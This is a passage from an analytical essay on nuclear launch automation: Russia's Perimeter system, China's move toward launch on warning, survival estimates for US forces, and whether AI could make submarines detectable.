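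Podvig relies partly on a poster, found by the Dossier Center itself, that shows the history of the military unit running the bunker. Planners first proposed a command post with "absolute" protection in the late 1970s. Surveyors confirmed in 1981 that radio signals could pass unusually well through the chosen mountain's rock, and construction began in 1982. Podvig thinks the rest of the chronology leaves no doubt that the site had been operating for some time before the recent work.

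Podvig's argument is more convincing. The procurement records are evidence of construction, but a claim of reactivation also needs evidence of an earlier shutdown, and the published findings include none. Andreyev's date of 2023 for combat duty suggests that something new entered service, but that could have been new equipment at a site that was already working.

Podvig also claims in his reply that it makes little difference whether a reserve command post runs in automated or automatic mode. If the rule is to send the order when certain conditions hold, he asks, does it matter whether an officer turns the key on seeing a red light or the light's signal goes straight to the key circuit?

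Whether an officer or a machine makes the final decision probably matters very little in a full-scale attack. With hundreds of explosions registered and no word from Moscow, an officer under a mountain would have no other information to consult and little reason to hesitate. The difference could matter a good deal in a more ambiguous case, such as one explosion during a communications failure. An officer might recognise an accident, as Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have done. Podvig also describes commanders who disregarded a mistaken order in the 1970s, which suggests that officers do not always follow orders automatically.

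According to Podvig, the automation to worry about comes at an earlier stage. In Russia, this is when people assess the warning data and issue the preliminary command. In the United States, it is when warning is assessed. Computers already do much of this work. If they did all of it, or if leaders approved whatever the computers reported, a sensor error could give Russia's reserve command post its authority to launch. The error still would not fire a missile as long as the post also had to wait for nuclear explosions. The danger of automated warning in Russia therefore depends on whether Russia really waits for them.

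### Waiting for the first explosion

The Soviet Union apparently did. The main source is Gennady Khromov, a defence-industry official who took part in Soviet decisions on strategic weapons from the 1960s and annotated his copy of Podvig's 2001 book. Podvig published two of the notes on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). They distinguish three ways of replying to an attack:

| Russian term | When the missiles leave |
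|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | After warning, before any warhead lands (launch on warning) |
| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | After the first warheads land, while the attack continues |
| *Otvetnyy udar* | After the attack is over (riding out) |

English-language writers often translate the middle term as launch on warning, and the 2001 chapter names it as one of the main Soviet options. Khromov corrected this, explaining that the order for the kind of strike the middle term describes could go out only after nuclear explosions on the country's territory. The American term "launch under attack" adds to the confusion because it sounds like the middle option but means the first.

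According to Khromov, riding out an attack was the primary option, partly because it gave leaders more time to decide. The Soviet Union adopted it around 1970, after a dispute between missile designers led the government to set up a commission on strategy. Podvig explains that the commission could reject launch on warning because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet planners did not need many of their missiles to survive. One document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

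Geography was another reason for the Soviet Union not to rely on launch on warning. The United States had forward radars and satellites that gave its president at least several minutes to decide. Soviet radars stood on or near Soviet territory and detected incoming missiles later. The satellites the Soviet Union later added could confirm an attack independently but gave its leaders little more time. Because they could not count on deciding before the first warheads landed, they needed a system that would work even if they had not.

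In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union gained the option of firing during an attack. This required missiles that could leave their silos while nearby silos were being hit, so engineers hardened everything from the electronics to the missile body. According to Khromov, this cost about as much as building hardened silos had a decade earlier. A government content to fire on warning would have had much less reason to pay for this, so the programme somewhat supports Khromov's account.

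A backup like Perimeter can make a nuclear power less likely to launch hastily. Leaders who expect to die in the first minutes of an attack, and who believe no one will retaliate unless they order it, have a strong reason to fire as soon as an alarm sounds. If they trust a reserve command post to retaliate for them, they can send the preliminary command and wait. If the alarm is false, no explosions follow and the post has no grounds to fire. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes the mechanism as insurance against both decapitation and an accidental launch on incomplete information, because leaders don't have to make an irreversible decision before an attack is confirmed. For the same reason, Podvig doubts that the best-known Soviet and Russian false alarms, including the one Stanislav Petrov reported as false in 1983, came as close to war as people usually think.

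The benefit went largely unnoticed in Washington. Podvig finds that Soviet leaders did not try to explain these procedures to the United States, and doubts that the Americans would have believed them. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) also notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever said explicitly that it would rely on retaliation after an attack.

Russia's current practice is less certain. Its 2020 nuclear policy reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Read literally, both allow launch on warning. War on the Rocks calls launch on warning only a possible addition to the older options. Podvig suspects the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, since the geography has not changed, but the 2019 post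 concedes that nobody outside really knows.

If Russia has moved to launch on warning, much of the reassurance disappears. A false alarm could then lead to a launch without any explosion to confirm an attack, and Perimeter would help only if leaders chose to wait and rely on it. Perimeter removes the fear that no launch order will survive, but leaders could still fire early for fear of losing the silos.

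### Switching to automatic mode in a crisis

Belyakov's proposal was for a system that leaders would switch on only in a "threatening period". Podvig presumes that they would have done this by issuing the preliminary command at the start of the crisis, before any missile had been detected. Compared with the normal procedure, this removes two human decisions and keeps the machinery the same:

| Step | Normal procedure | Automatic mode in a crisis |
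|---|---|---|
| Warning | Software raises an alarm and officers assess it | No alarm needed |
| Preliminary command | Leaders issue it after the alarm | Leaders issue it in advance |
| Confirmation | Equipment detects explosions and loss of contact | The same |
| Launch order, if leaders are lost | Officers in the reserve post decide | Equipment sends it |
| Silo missiles | Fire without crews on the command rocket's signal | The same |

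Suppose a conventional war has begun, the system is in automatic mode, and strikes on communications have cut Moscow off. A nuclear weapon then explodes by accident at a Russian base. Both remaining conditions hold, although nobody has launched a nuclear attack. Under the normal procedure, no missile alarm would have justified the preliminary command, and officers in the bunker could have asked why a nuclear attack consisted of one explosion. The designers could guard against this by requiring more explosions, but that would make the system less reliable against a small attack aimed only at the leadership, the attack it exists to deter.

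A crisis also makes each signal less reliable. Losing contact with the national leadership would be extraordinary in peacetime, but in a war jamming or damaged cables could cause it. Explosions of uncertain origin would also be more likely. Automatic mode would therefore be in use when its conditions were most likely to be met by mistake.

Leaders could also issue the preliminary command early and leave the final step to officers. The 2001 chapter describes this as possible once forces are on high alert, even without a warning signal. If the leaders were then cut off, the officers' judgement would be the only safeguard left, so replacing the officers with equipment would be a bigger change in a crisis than Podvig's question about the red light implies.

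Switching to automatic mode would therefore raise *b*, the rival's accident risk in the earlier arithmetic, but that increase is not in itself a reason for Washington to automate. Nothing the investigators found at Kosvinsky Kamen would help Russia find American submarines or cut American communications.

### What outsiders can check

Satellite images and purchasing records can establish that Russia has enlarged the bunker and roughly what kind of equipment it installed there, but not what each part is for. The *Sunday Times* acknowledged this limit, according to BFM.ru's report on *The Times* (2026). According to the same report, Alexander Arbatov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, considers the foreign coverage mostly conjecture. The Kremlin did not answer the investigators' questions.

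Accounts of the procedure agree partly because they share sources. Blair relied on Yarynich. The notes to the 2001 chapter acknowledge that there is almost no information about the Russian command system and cite Blair and Yarynich for much of what follows. Podvig's 2025 paper draws on Yarynich again and on Khromov. Yarynich and Khromov were well placed, but they knew the Soviet system best, and Khromov died in 2007. Belyakov's memorandum is valuable because it is independent of them. The 2025 paper says it is unknown how much freedom the officers in the reserve post have today.

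Russian newspapers are a poor substitute. In *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"*, an article in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, Marina Esina (2026) wrote that software based on artificial intelligence decides whether to launch the command rockets and can act without the Defence Ministry. She also described a timer that leaders can set, which closely resembles a plan that was rejected, according to the 2001 chapter. The article gives no source for either claim and misspells Yarynich's name. A day later the newspaper's sister magazine, *Rodina*, covered the same investigation but did not mention artificial intelligence.

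The facts that matter most to the dispute are the hardest to observe. A satellite can photograph a new tunnel entrance, but it cannot detect which mode the equipment inside is in, how many explosions the detectors must register, or whether a leader has issued the preliminary command early. Russia could change any of these in a crisis without moving a vehicle. If the United States automated its own launch decision to match Russia's automatic mode, it would not know whether Russia had ever used that mode.

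## Finding out what China has automated

China is building sensors and alert missiles that would let its leaders fire before an attack lands, whereas Russia's Perimeter sends a launch order after one has landed. The Pentagon calls China's approach "early warning counterstrike," a translation of the Chinese military's term. Erickson (2025), in *The Pentagon's New China Report*, describes it as essentially launch on warning.

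For decades China planned to do without early warning. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, discussed how large a change adopting it would be in a 2026 seminar for Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. China has long stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have delayed retaliation by hours or possibly days. Cheng (2025) explains in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* that China reasoned that a country able to strike back after an attack did not need early warning. Americans who oppose matching a rival's automation now make nearly the same argument, so it matters why China seems to be abandoning it.

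### The Pentagon's figures and the minutes they leave

Most of the public detail comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress released that December. It covers four developments:

- China probably launched two more early warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Their infrared sensors can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.
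- Large ground radars, which detect missiles thousands of kilometres away, can probably confirm what the satellites saw.
- China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles, which crews can fire at short notice.
- In December 2024 the Chinese military launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as a counterstrike on warning would require.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long Chinese leaders would have to decide. The Pentagon does not specify whether the three to four minutes run from launch or from detection, so the alert could arrive three to five and a half minutes after launch. Nobody outside China knows how long its forces need to send an order and fire, so the table uses the American figure of about three minutes.

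| Event | Minutes after launch |
|---|---|
| Satellite detects the missile | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches a command centre | 3 to 5.5 |
| Last moment to give the order | 27 |
| Warhead lands | 30 |

That leaves between 21.5 and 24 minutes for assessment and decision. The American maximum is 17 minutes, but that count starts only after radar confirmation. A missile that covers 10,000 kilometres in 30 minutes averages about 5.5 kilometres a second. If Chinese radars picked it up 4,000 kilometres from its target, leaders who waited for radar confirmation would have about 12 minutes until impact and about nine to decide.

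A missile launched from a submarine closer to China would leave less time. If its flight took 15 minutes, leaders acting on the satellite alert alone would have between 6.5 and nine minutes to decide. Cheng quotes an estimate by Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals, that the Chinese posture would allow only "a couple of minutes of deliberation". That seems too low for a missile with a 30-minute flight if leaders act on satellite data. It is plausible for a submarine attack, or if officers spend most of the time confirming the warning and getting Xi Jinping on the line.

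China may not be ready to launch on warning yet. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that it has the warning sensors, missiles on alert, and a command system fast enough to connect them that a rudimentary version requires, but they do not think it has adopted the posture. The Pentagon likewise describes a capability that China is still trying to achieve and will probably keep refining for the rest of the decade.

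Some of the evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The missiles launched in December 2024 came from a training centre, so the exercise showed that crews can fire several silo missiles quickly, but not that a warning from space can set off the whole sequence. A missile in a silo also may not carry a warhead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) puts the Chinese stockpile at about 620 warheads, but Cheng cites an estimate that only 24 are on missiles. If that is roughly right, most of the silos could not fire on warning without hours of preparation. Corruption has also caused problems, and the Pentagon mentions silo lids that malfunctioned.

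### Why faster warning is not automated launch

Everything the Pentagon describes gets information faster to a person who then decides. Satellites and radars detect an attack, software classifies it, and a "command authority" may order a reply. The clearest Chinese description, which Cheng quotes from a 2013 military textbook, also leaves the choice to people. It says China "can" launch rapidly once it has confirmed that an enemy has fired nuclear missiles. A 2020 textbook with the same title drops the passage but still calls for high alert. Cheng takes the omission to mean that China wants to be able to fire early without committing itself to doing so.

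China can also speed up a launch without automating any decision, by passing the order through fewer people. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites an assessment that a nuclear order would probably go from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, straight to the launch units, skipping the headquarters in between.

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China is unlikely to keep an automated retaliation system. They cite a 2021 article in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* that warned against such systems, and the 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over nuclear use. Cheng adds that Xi has centralised power and doubts his army's reliability, so he is unlikely to delegate authority to officers in advance. But a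 leader who distrusts his officers might prefer a machine to a delegate, so Xi's purges of the missile force are weak evidence against automation.

The automation closest to the launch decision is software that judges whether an attack is real. Chinese military researchers want to merge data from different sensors into a single assessment, partly to save time. Richter and Tom point out that officers might then be unable to tell whether two independent sensors had agreed. Americans call the requirement for such agreement dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks this safeguard, although its satellites and radars could provide it. They also cite an official at a missile-force research academy who won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

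Richter and Tom's conclusion about the safeguard is plausible but not secure, because it relies heavily on technical journals, whose contributors want to solve engineering problems and do not write the rules for launching missiles. They say that nobody outside can judge the matter with high confidence. They would change their minds if they saw separate assessments for each type of sensor, merged verdicts used only as advice, or Chinese leaders discussing false alarms more. Those signs would show how carefully people check a warning, but not whether a launch requires people at all.

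More satellites, quicker alerts and more missiles on alert would not settle that question either, because a state needs them whether a person or a computer gives the order. More telling evidence would be:

- a data link from the warning computers to the silos' launch controls that bypasses the command posts
- an exercise in which missiles leave after a simulated warning and no one gives an order
- written rules for launching if leaders fail to respond in time
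- silos that can fire without a crew, or a backup transmitter like Russia's command rockets

As in Russia, outsiders could find the hardware far more easily than the rules or the data link. Official wording is a poor guide to what China has automated. Saalman notes that a November 2025 Chinese policy paper went back to promising human control over "relevant weapon systems", without naming nuclear ones. This makes China's position less clear, but it isn't evidence that China has built a new automated system.

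### What SIPRI found about AI

Saalman's survey, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in February 2026, is the broadest public attempt to list where China uses AI in and around its nuclear forces. For early warning, a state-owned missile company began work in 2015 on using deep learning to detect targets and combine data from several radars. The Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on software to predict the path of hypersonic gliders. Military researchers have also connected an experimental AI system to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human opponents.

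Many of Saalman's other entries concern detection. In 2022 China equipped an Earth-observation satellite, Jilin-1, with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95% precision, and another satellite tracked an American aircraft carrier. The navy has bought ocean-mapping services from a company whose underwater drones could help detect submarines. None of the Chinese systems on Saalman's list chooses a nuclear response or sends a launch order. The satellites and drones could still matter to the dispute, because a state that can find its rival's forces may be able to destroy them.

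The survey describes China's use of AI more tentatively in its chapters than in its summary. According to the summary, China "has integrated" precision guidance into the DF-26, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and decision-making functions into two bombers. According to the chapters, AI "would" improve the DF-26's ability to hit moving ships, and the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". Saalman explains that she looked for the systems with the strongest potential for AI and that information on its exact role is not always available.

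She also acknowledges that she relies on secondary sources. China publishes principles for its nuclear forces but few operational details, so most information about its command system comes from outside analysts and Chinese academics. For particular weapons, she uses newspapers, trade publications and company websites. Many of the military contracts come from a single 2021 study of 2020 purchases by an American research centre. AI has changed so much since then that little can be inferred from those contracts about what the Chinese military uses today. Her survey is good evidence that China is interested in AI for nearly every supporting task, but much weaker evidence that any particular nuclear system contains it.

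### Why China wants to fire on warning

Nobody outside the leadership knows Xi's reasons, and Zhao thinks some Chinese officials may not know them either. Specialists offer several explanations, with different implications for whether the United States could slow China down.

The first is fear that the United States could disarm China. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that threats to China's ability to retaliate could push it to enlarge its force or adopt launch on warning. Analysts discovered the new silo fields six years later, and China has since both enlarged its force and moved toward launch on warning. That fits their warning, but they raised both responses only as possibilities, and China could have acted for other reasons. Cheng reports that Fiona Cunningham still holds that China aims to prevent nuclear coercion and guarantee retaliation, and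 that only the means have changed. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, also sees the build-up as a response to American policies, while other analysts stress American missile defences, which could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

Chinese authors describe the same fear. In a 2018 report that Saalman summarises, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University wrote that American AI could do harm just by weakening confidence that China could retaliate, even if it could not find every Chinese missile. They worried most about software that tracks mobile launchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that the concern persists among military researchers. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, traces the concern further back, arguing that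 since the 1960s Chinese leaders have sized their force according to whom they saw as the main adversary.

If fear is the motive, the United States could slow China's automation by limiting missile defences, precision weapons that can reach Chinese silos, or software for tracking launchers. Keeping the American launch decision slow and human would not address that fear, because Chinese missiles are no safer when an American president takes longer to respond to an attack. Matching China's automation would not reassure China either, and it could make matters worse if Chinese planners took a faster American launch system for preparation to strike first. Limits on the weapons and software China fears would probably come too late to stop its satellites and radars, but they might persuade it to keep fewer missiles on alert.

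On this account, China resembles the state in the earlier arithmetic that starts with a low chance of retaliating and has much to gain by raising it. But China is responding to automated American surveillance with faster warning, which is a different step from the one the United States has automated.

China may instead be imitating the other large powers. The United States has long kept the option of launching under attack, and Saalman finds that American systems feature prominently in Chinese technical papers. Logan and Saunders believe that China mainly wants a force that can survive a first strike. According to Cheng, they allowed in earlier work that it might seek parity if its leaders decided that great-power status required it. But imitation doesn't explain the timing well, because the United States had a launch-on-warning capability for decades without China building its own. Poverty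 and lack of technology account for part of the delay, but Chinese doctrine also held that early warning was unnecessary.

If imitation explains China's automation, the United States would do more harm by matching it than under any other explanation. Matching would give China a newer model to copy, and perhaps a new mark of great-power status. American restraint that China could see, such as publicly giving up launch under attack, might help, but a change in what counts as normal for a great power would take years to influence Chinese planning.

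A third group of analysts thinks Beijing wants more options, especially in a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon believes that China increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to limit foreign involvement in a conventional war and is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons for limited strikes. Erickson (2025), summarizing the Pentagon's findings, lists early warning counterstrike among the capabilities that would give Beijing more flexibility as a conflict escalates. If the United States could no longer hope to destroy China's silos in a first strike, China could fight a conventional war with less fear of US nuclear threats.

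This explanation fits the low-yield warheads better than it fits launch on warning, which offers little flexibility once an attack is under way. If it is correct, neither restraining American launch procedures nor matching China's would slow China much. Beijing would want to keep American forces out of a war over Taiwan, and that depends on whether Washington would fight for the island and with what forces, not on how fast it can launch its missiles.

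Fear seems the best explanation for early warning counterstrike in particular, because infrared satellites and long-range radars are mainly useful to a state that expects missiles to be fired at it. Fear need not explain the whole build-up, which Zhao attributes to both insecurity and ambition. He argues that a closed circle of loyalists around Xi has stifled the debate that might once have restrained it. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, adds that widening gaps in perception now shape the relationship more than deliberate strategy does.

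In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) reports that Chinese officials want the two countries to stabilise their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues. An American offer confined to launch procedures would therefore probably go unanswered, even if its terms were sensible. If Zhao is right, Beijing might not see a technical concession as restraint at all, and a new American launch system could easily confirm its worst assumptions.

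## Testing whether one's forces would survive

A rival's automation endangers a second-strike force only if it helps the rival to find, track or hit the weapons. Few of the Russian and Chinese measures do:

| Measure | What its owner gains | American weapons at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter and the Kosvinsky Kamen bunker | A launch order after the leaders are dead | None |
| Chinese warning satellites and radars | Time to fire before an attack lands | None |
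| Chinese solid-fuelled missiles in silos | A quick reply, or a quick first strike | Silo missiles, in principle |
| More Russian warheads, or more accurate ones | A heavier first strike | Silo missiles |
| Russian cruise missiles near the coast | A strike with little warning | Bombers, and submarines in port |
| Chinese seabed sensors, underwater drones and sonar software | Better tracking at sea | Submarines on patrol |

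Only the last row clearly combines automation with a threat to American retaliation. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) think China is pairing early warning with a few deployed warheads to strengthen its second strike. Gebara (2026) told Congress that China's move toward launch on warning would give its leaders new options for coercion. That complaint is serious, but it differs from a claim that China could disarm the United States.

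China's silo missiles are harder to classify, because missiles that can be launched quickly in retaliation can also be used to strike first. For now China has too few warheads to destroy the 400 American silo missiles, since aiming two at each would take 800, more than its whole stockpile.

### Counting what would be left

Analysts usually count each kind of weapon separately, as Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* does. In round numbers, eight submarines at sea, with 20 missiles each and four warheads per missile, carry 640 warheads. If an enemy sinks half the submarines, 320 warheads remain.

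*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public figures. The Navy has 14 missile submarines and usually keeps eight to ten at sea. Each carries up to 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads apiece, or about 90 warheads per submarine, so the submarines at sea carry about 720 to 900 warheads in total. The Congressional Research Service counts around 1,000 warheads on 12 operational submarines, or about 83 each.

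Only four or five of the submarines at sea are on "hard alert", ready to fire from their assigned patrol areas. The others would need hours or days to get ready. A president who fired at once could therefore count on about 360 warheads from four submarines. Waiting would make all 720 available, if the submarines survived and received their orders.

Silo missiles never move, so an enemy can aim at every one. The United States has 400, each with a single warhead, spread over 450 silos. In *Launch Under Attack* (War on the Rocks, 2023), Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT simulated four Russian attacks on them, running each 10,000 times. About 205 missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo. About 102 survived an attack with every deployed Russian ballistic missile, which put three or four warheads on each silo. The model assumed that no Russian missile failed and that no explosion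 disturbed the warheads arriving after it, so more US missiles would probably survive a real attack by the same force.

Bombers are more exposed. About 60 have nuclear missions, and only two of their bases can store nuclear weapons today, though the Air Force plans to have five by the 2030s. Bombers have not stood daily nuclear alert since 1991. With enough warning, crews could load them and scatter them to smaller airfields, some in Canada. The safest assumption is that none would survive a surprise attack.

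The table below assumes eight submarines at sea, the largest simulated attack on the silos, and the loss of everything in port or at a bomber base. It also assumes that 80% of the surviving warheads reach their targets. The 80% is a guess, because there is no good public figure for the reliability of the submarines' Trident missiles.

| Force | Deployed warheads | Left after a surprise attack | Reaching their targets |
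|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines at sea | 720 | 720 | 576 |
| Submarines in port | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Silo missiles | 400 | 102 | 82 |
| Bombers | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,670 | 822 | 658 |

### How many submarines an enemy would have to sink

There is no agreement on how many warheads are enough to deter. Soviet planners, in a document Podvig describes, thought it worth being able to destroy 80 American targets after an attack. Montoya and Kemp estimate that if the United States planned to fire all 400 of its silo missiles at Russia, about 100 of them would be left for leadership, industry and other targets outside Russia's nuclear forces. The calculations here use 100 warheads on target as the minimum for deterring one rival.

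One American submarine would deliver about 72 warheads, and two would deliver 144. Leaving the silos aside, an attacker would have to sink seven of the eight submarines at sea, at nearly the same time, to limit retaliation to one submarine's warheads. If it sank them over several weeks, the president would have weeks to respond, and a faster launch system would make no difference.

Suppose that each submarine has the same independent chance *p* of being destroyed. The chance that at least two of the eight survive is

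1 − *p*⁸ − 8*p*⁷(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10%, at least two survivors are practically certain. The chance is 96% if *p* is 50%, 74% if *p* is 70%, and 19% if *p* is 90%. It drops below 95%, the figure used for a secure state in the earlier test for matching, when *p* exceeds about 53%.

The formula overstates the defender's chance of retaliating because it treats the loss of each submarine as independent. A new kind of sensor, or a spy with the patrol plans, could expose every submarine at once. If there were a 10% chance that a rival secretly had such a method, the chance of retaliating from the sea could not exceed 90%, however many submarines were at sea. That is a good reason to keep a second kind of weapon that doesn't depend on hiding in the ocean.

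The same calculation gives a lower chance of retaliation for a weaker force such as China's. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, China keeps one of its six missile submarines at sea, and that class is about a hundred times noisier than American and Russian submarines. With a single submarine at sea, the chance that China could retaliate from the sea is 1 − *p*. CSIS also doubts that China's silos add much to its second-strike capability unless China can launch under attack. A government in that position has reason to want to be able to launch quickly.

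### Whether silo missiles must leave before the warheads land

Analysts disagree about whether the United States needs launch under attack to save its silo missiles. Montoya and Kemp argue that it does not. If the United States fired all 400 on warning, about 300 would go to Russia's nuclear forces, two for each of 126 silos and four for each of 12 bases, leaving 100 for all other targets. If the president waited and Russia fired all its ballistic missiles, most of those 300 would have no worthwhile targets left. The 102 American missiles that survived could cover the targets originally assigned to the other 100.

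Montoya and Kemp's claim that the United States might have more weapons per target after an attack holds only if Russia fires everything, so it is too strong as a general rule. The largest simulated attack used about 1,390 warheads. In the smallest, Russia would use 400 and keep nearly 1,000. Many of its silos would still hold missiles, so the 205 surviving American missiles would have more targets to cover than Montoya and Kemp allow. Their more modest claim, that enough American silo missiles would survive to do Russia terrible damage, holds in all four simulations.

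Lowther and Derek Williams, an Air Force bomber officer, defended the option in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* (2023). They say its main purpose is to deter an attack, since Vladimir Putin cannot know whether his warheads would hit empty silos. They also worry that if the United States took its missiles off alert, Russia could strike once, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and strike those again. Against missiles on alert, Russia has to aim several warheads at each silo from the start.

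This second argument depends on treating giving up launch under attack and taking missiles off alert as one decision. Lowther and Williams say that only taking missiles off alert would prove that the United States had given up launch under attack. But a president could keep the missiles ready to fire and still wait for the first explosions. A second wave of Russian land-based missiles would need about another half-hour to arrive, while American crews can fire within about two minutes of receiving an order. Russia would be able to assess the first strike and hit the missiles again only if the president still hadn't decided by then or couldn't get an order through.

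Lowther and Williams also expect an attack to begin with strikes on warning satellites, radars and command posts. If so, a president might not have the data needed to launch under attack. Montoya and Kemp point out that ground-based lasers could also disable the satellites. Launching under attack is most useful against an enemy that leaves American sensors alone, and an enemy trying to destroy 400 silos is unlikely to do that.

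Official statements support Montoya and Kemp on survival, though not on policy. In its 2022 nuclear review, which they quote, the Pentagon kept the option but denied relying on it. *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec* (Kadlec, 2026), testimony by the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear deterrence policy, calls the land-based missile "highly survivable" and the most responsive part of the force. If he is right about survival, the president has less need to launch it quickly.

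Another defence of silo missiles is hard to reconcile with launching them early. An article from NDU Press (2025) argues that the missile fields would absorb warheads that might otherwise hit cities, and cites estimates of 75 million casualties in a war with the silos and 125 million in one without them. But the more confident an enemy is that the United States will launch on warning, the less reason it has to aim at the silos, because it would expect them to be empty when its warheads arrive.

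The uncertainty that Lowther and Williams value does deter somewhat, but the United States already gets it from a president who might launch in time. A machine that made the launch certain would add little for a country that can also retaliate from the sea. All four authors would prefer a force that can absorb an attack. Lowther and Williams recommend mobile missiles, more deeply buried facilities, and bombers dispersed on nuclear alert. These projects are slow and expensive, but none requires a machine to decide on a launch.

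### Lieber and Press on accuracy and sensing

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known argument against taking survival for granted. Governments protect their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, hiding them, and having many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have undermined hardening and that better sensors and computers are undermining concealment, while arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War. On this view, a state has to keep defending its second-strike force against new technology and could lose it.

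A standard formula shows why accuracy matters so much to silos. If a warhead destroys a silo when it lands within distance *r*, and half of all warheads land within distance *c* of their target, the chance that the silo survives one warhead is

0.5^((*r*/*c*)²)

Montoya and Kemp's attack with one warhead per silo destroyed about half the missiles, which is what the formula gives when *r* and *c* are equal. If Russia could halve the distance by which its warheads typically miss, the silo's chance of surviving would fall from 50% to about 6%. One warhead per silo would then leave about 25 of the 400 missiles, and two per silo would leave one or two. If 15% of the warheads never arrived, two per silo would leave about 16.

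Lieber and Press have a strong case about silos. The estimate of 102 survivors depends on the accuracy of today's Russian missiles, and better guidance could bring it close to zero without Russia automating any part of its launch decision. The number of Russian warheads matters too. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian deployed weapons, expired in February 2026. In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, Knox (2026) estimated that without the treaty the two countries could add hundreds of warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. With twice as many warheads, Russia could carry out the largest simulated attack and keep as many warheads in reserve as it used. Lowther and Williams thought in 2023 that Russia was very unlikely to strike first before such a buildup.

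But losing most of the silo missiles would reduce the American total by only about a tenth. If 16 survived instead of 102, about 590 warheads would reach their targets instead of 658. Accuracy doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know where the target is, so the argument depends on whether sensors can find submarines. Much of Lieber and Press's evidence also concerns what American weapons and sensors could do to other countries, so it is a better guide to Chinese fears than to American ones.

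### Whether AI could find the submarines

The most alarming figure comes from Chinese articles, reported by Asia Times, which claim that an AI system for hunting submarines cuts a target's chance of survival to 5%. If each of eight American submarines on patrol had that chance, the probability that at least two would survive an attack would be under 6%.

Asia Times also cites two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, who say that to achieve such a result the hunter would need several layers of connected sensors, some listening and some sending out sound, and presumably a lot of data on the sounds each target makes. The Chinese developers do not have all this yet. According to DW, they hope future versions will work with drone swarms, surface ships and underwater robots.

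China is also developing undersea sensors. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned five-layer network and a 2025 exercise in which Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks of the submarines they were hunting. Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that Chinese seabed systems could complicate Western naval operations over time. These systems are a serious problem for American attack submarines, which would have to operate near China in a war over Taiwan, but missile submarines can stay away.

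Missile submarines can stay very far from their targets. The Trident missile has a range of more than 12,000 kilometres, so a submarine could hit a given target from anywhere at sea within a circle that covers about 65% of the Earth's surface, land included. Actual patrol areas are smaller but would still be extremely hard to search. A sensor that could hear a submarine 10 kilometres away would cover about 314 square kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres, an area the size of Canada, would take about 32,000 such sensors, or over 39,000 if their range fell by 10%. Their range may be falling, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming water is shortening the distances at which sonar can detect submarines in most areas.

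Forecasts of whether submarines can stay hidden vary widely. An article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will Science and Technology Make the Oceans Transparent?* (2020) judged this likely by the 2050s, using a model that its makers called inherently subjective. Stefanick (2025) points out that the owner of a missile submarine can use the same sensors and drones to detect whatever is hunting it. Because it is hard to track a submarine across an ocean for long, he expects the new technology to help the submarines more than the hunters.

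The newest technical assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), reaches the same conclusion. It examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

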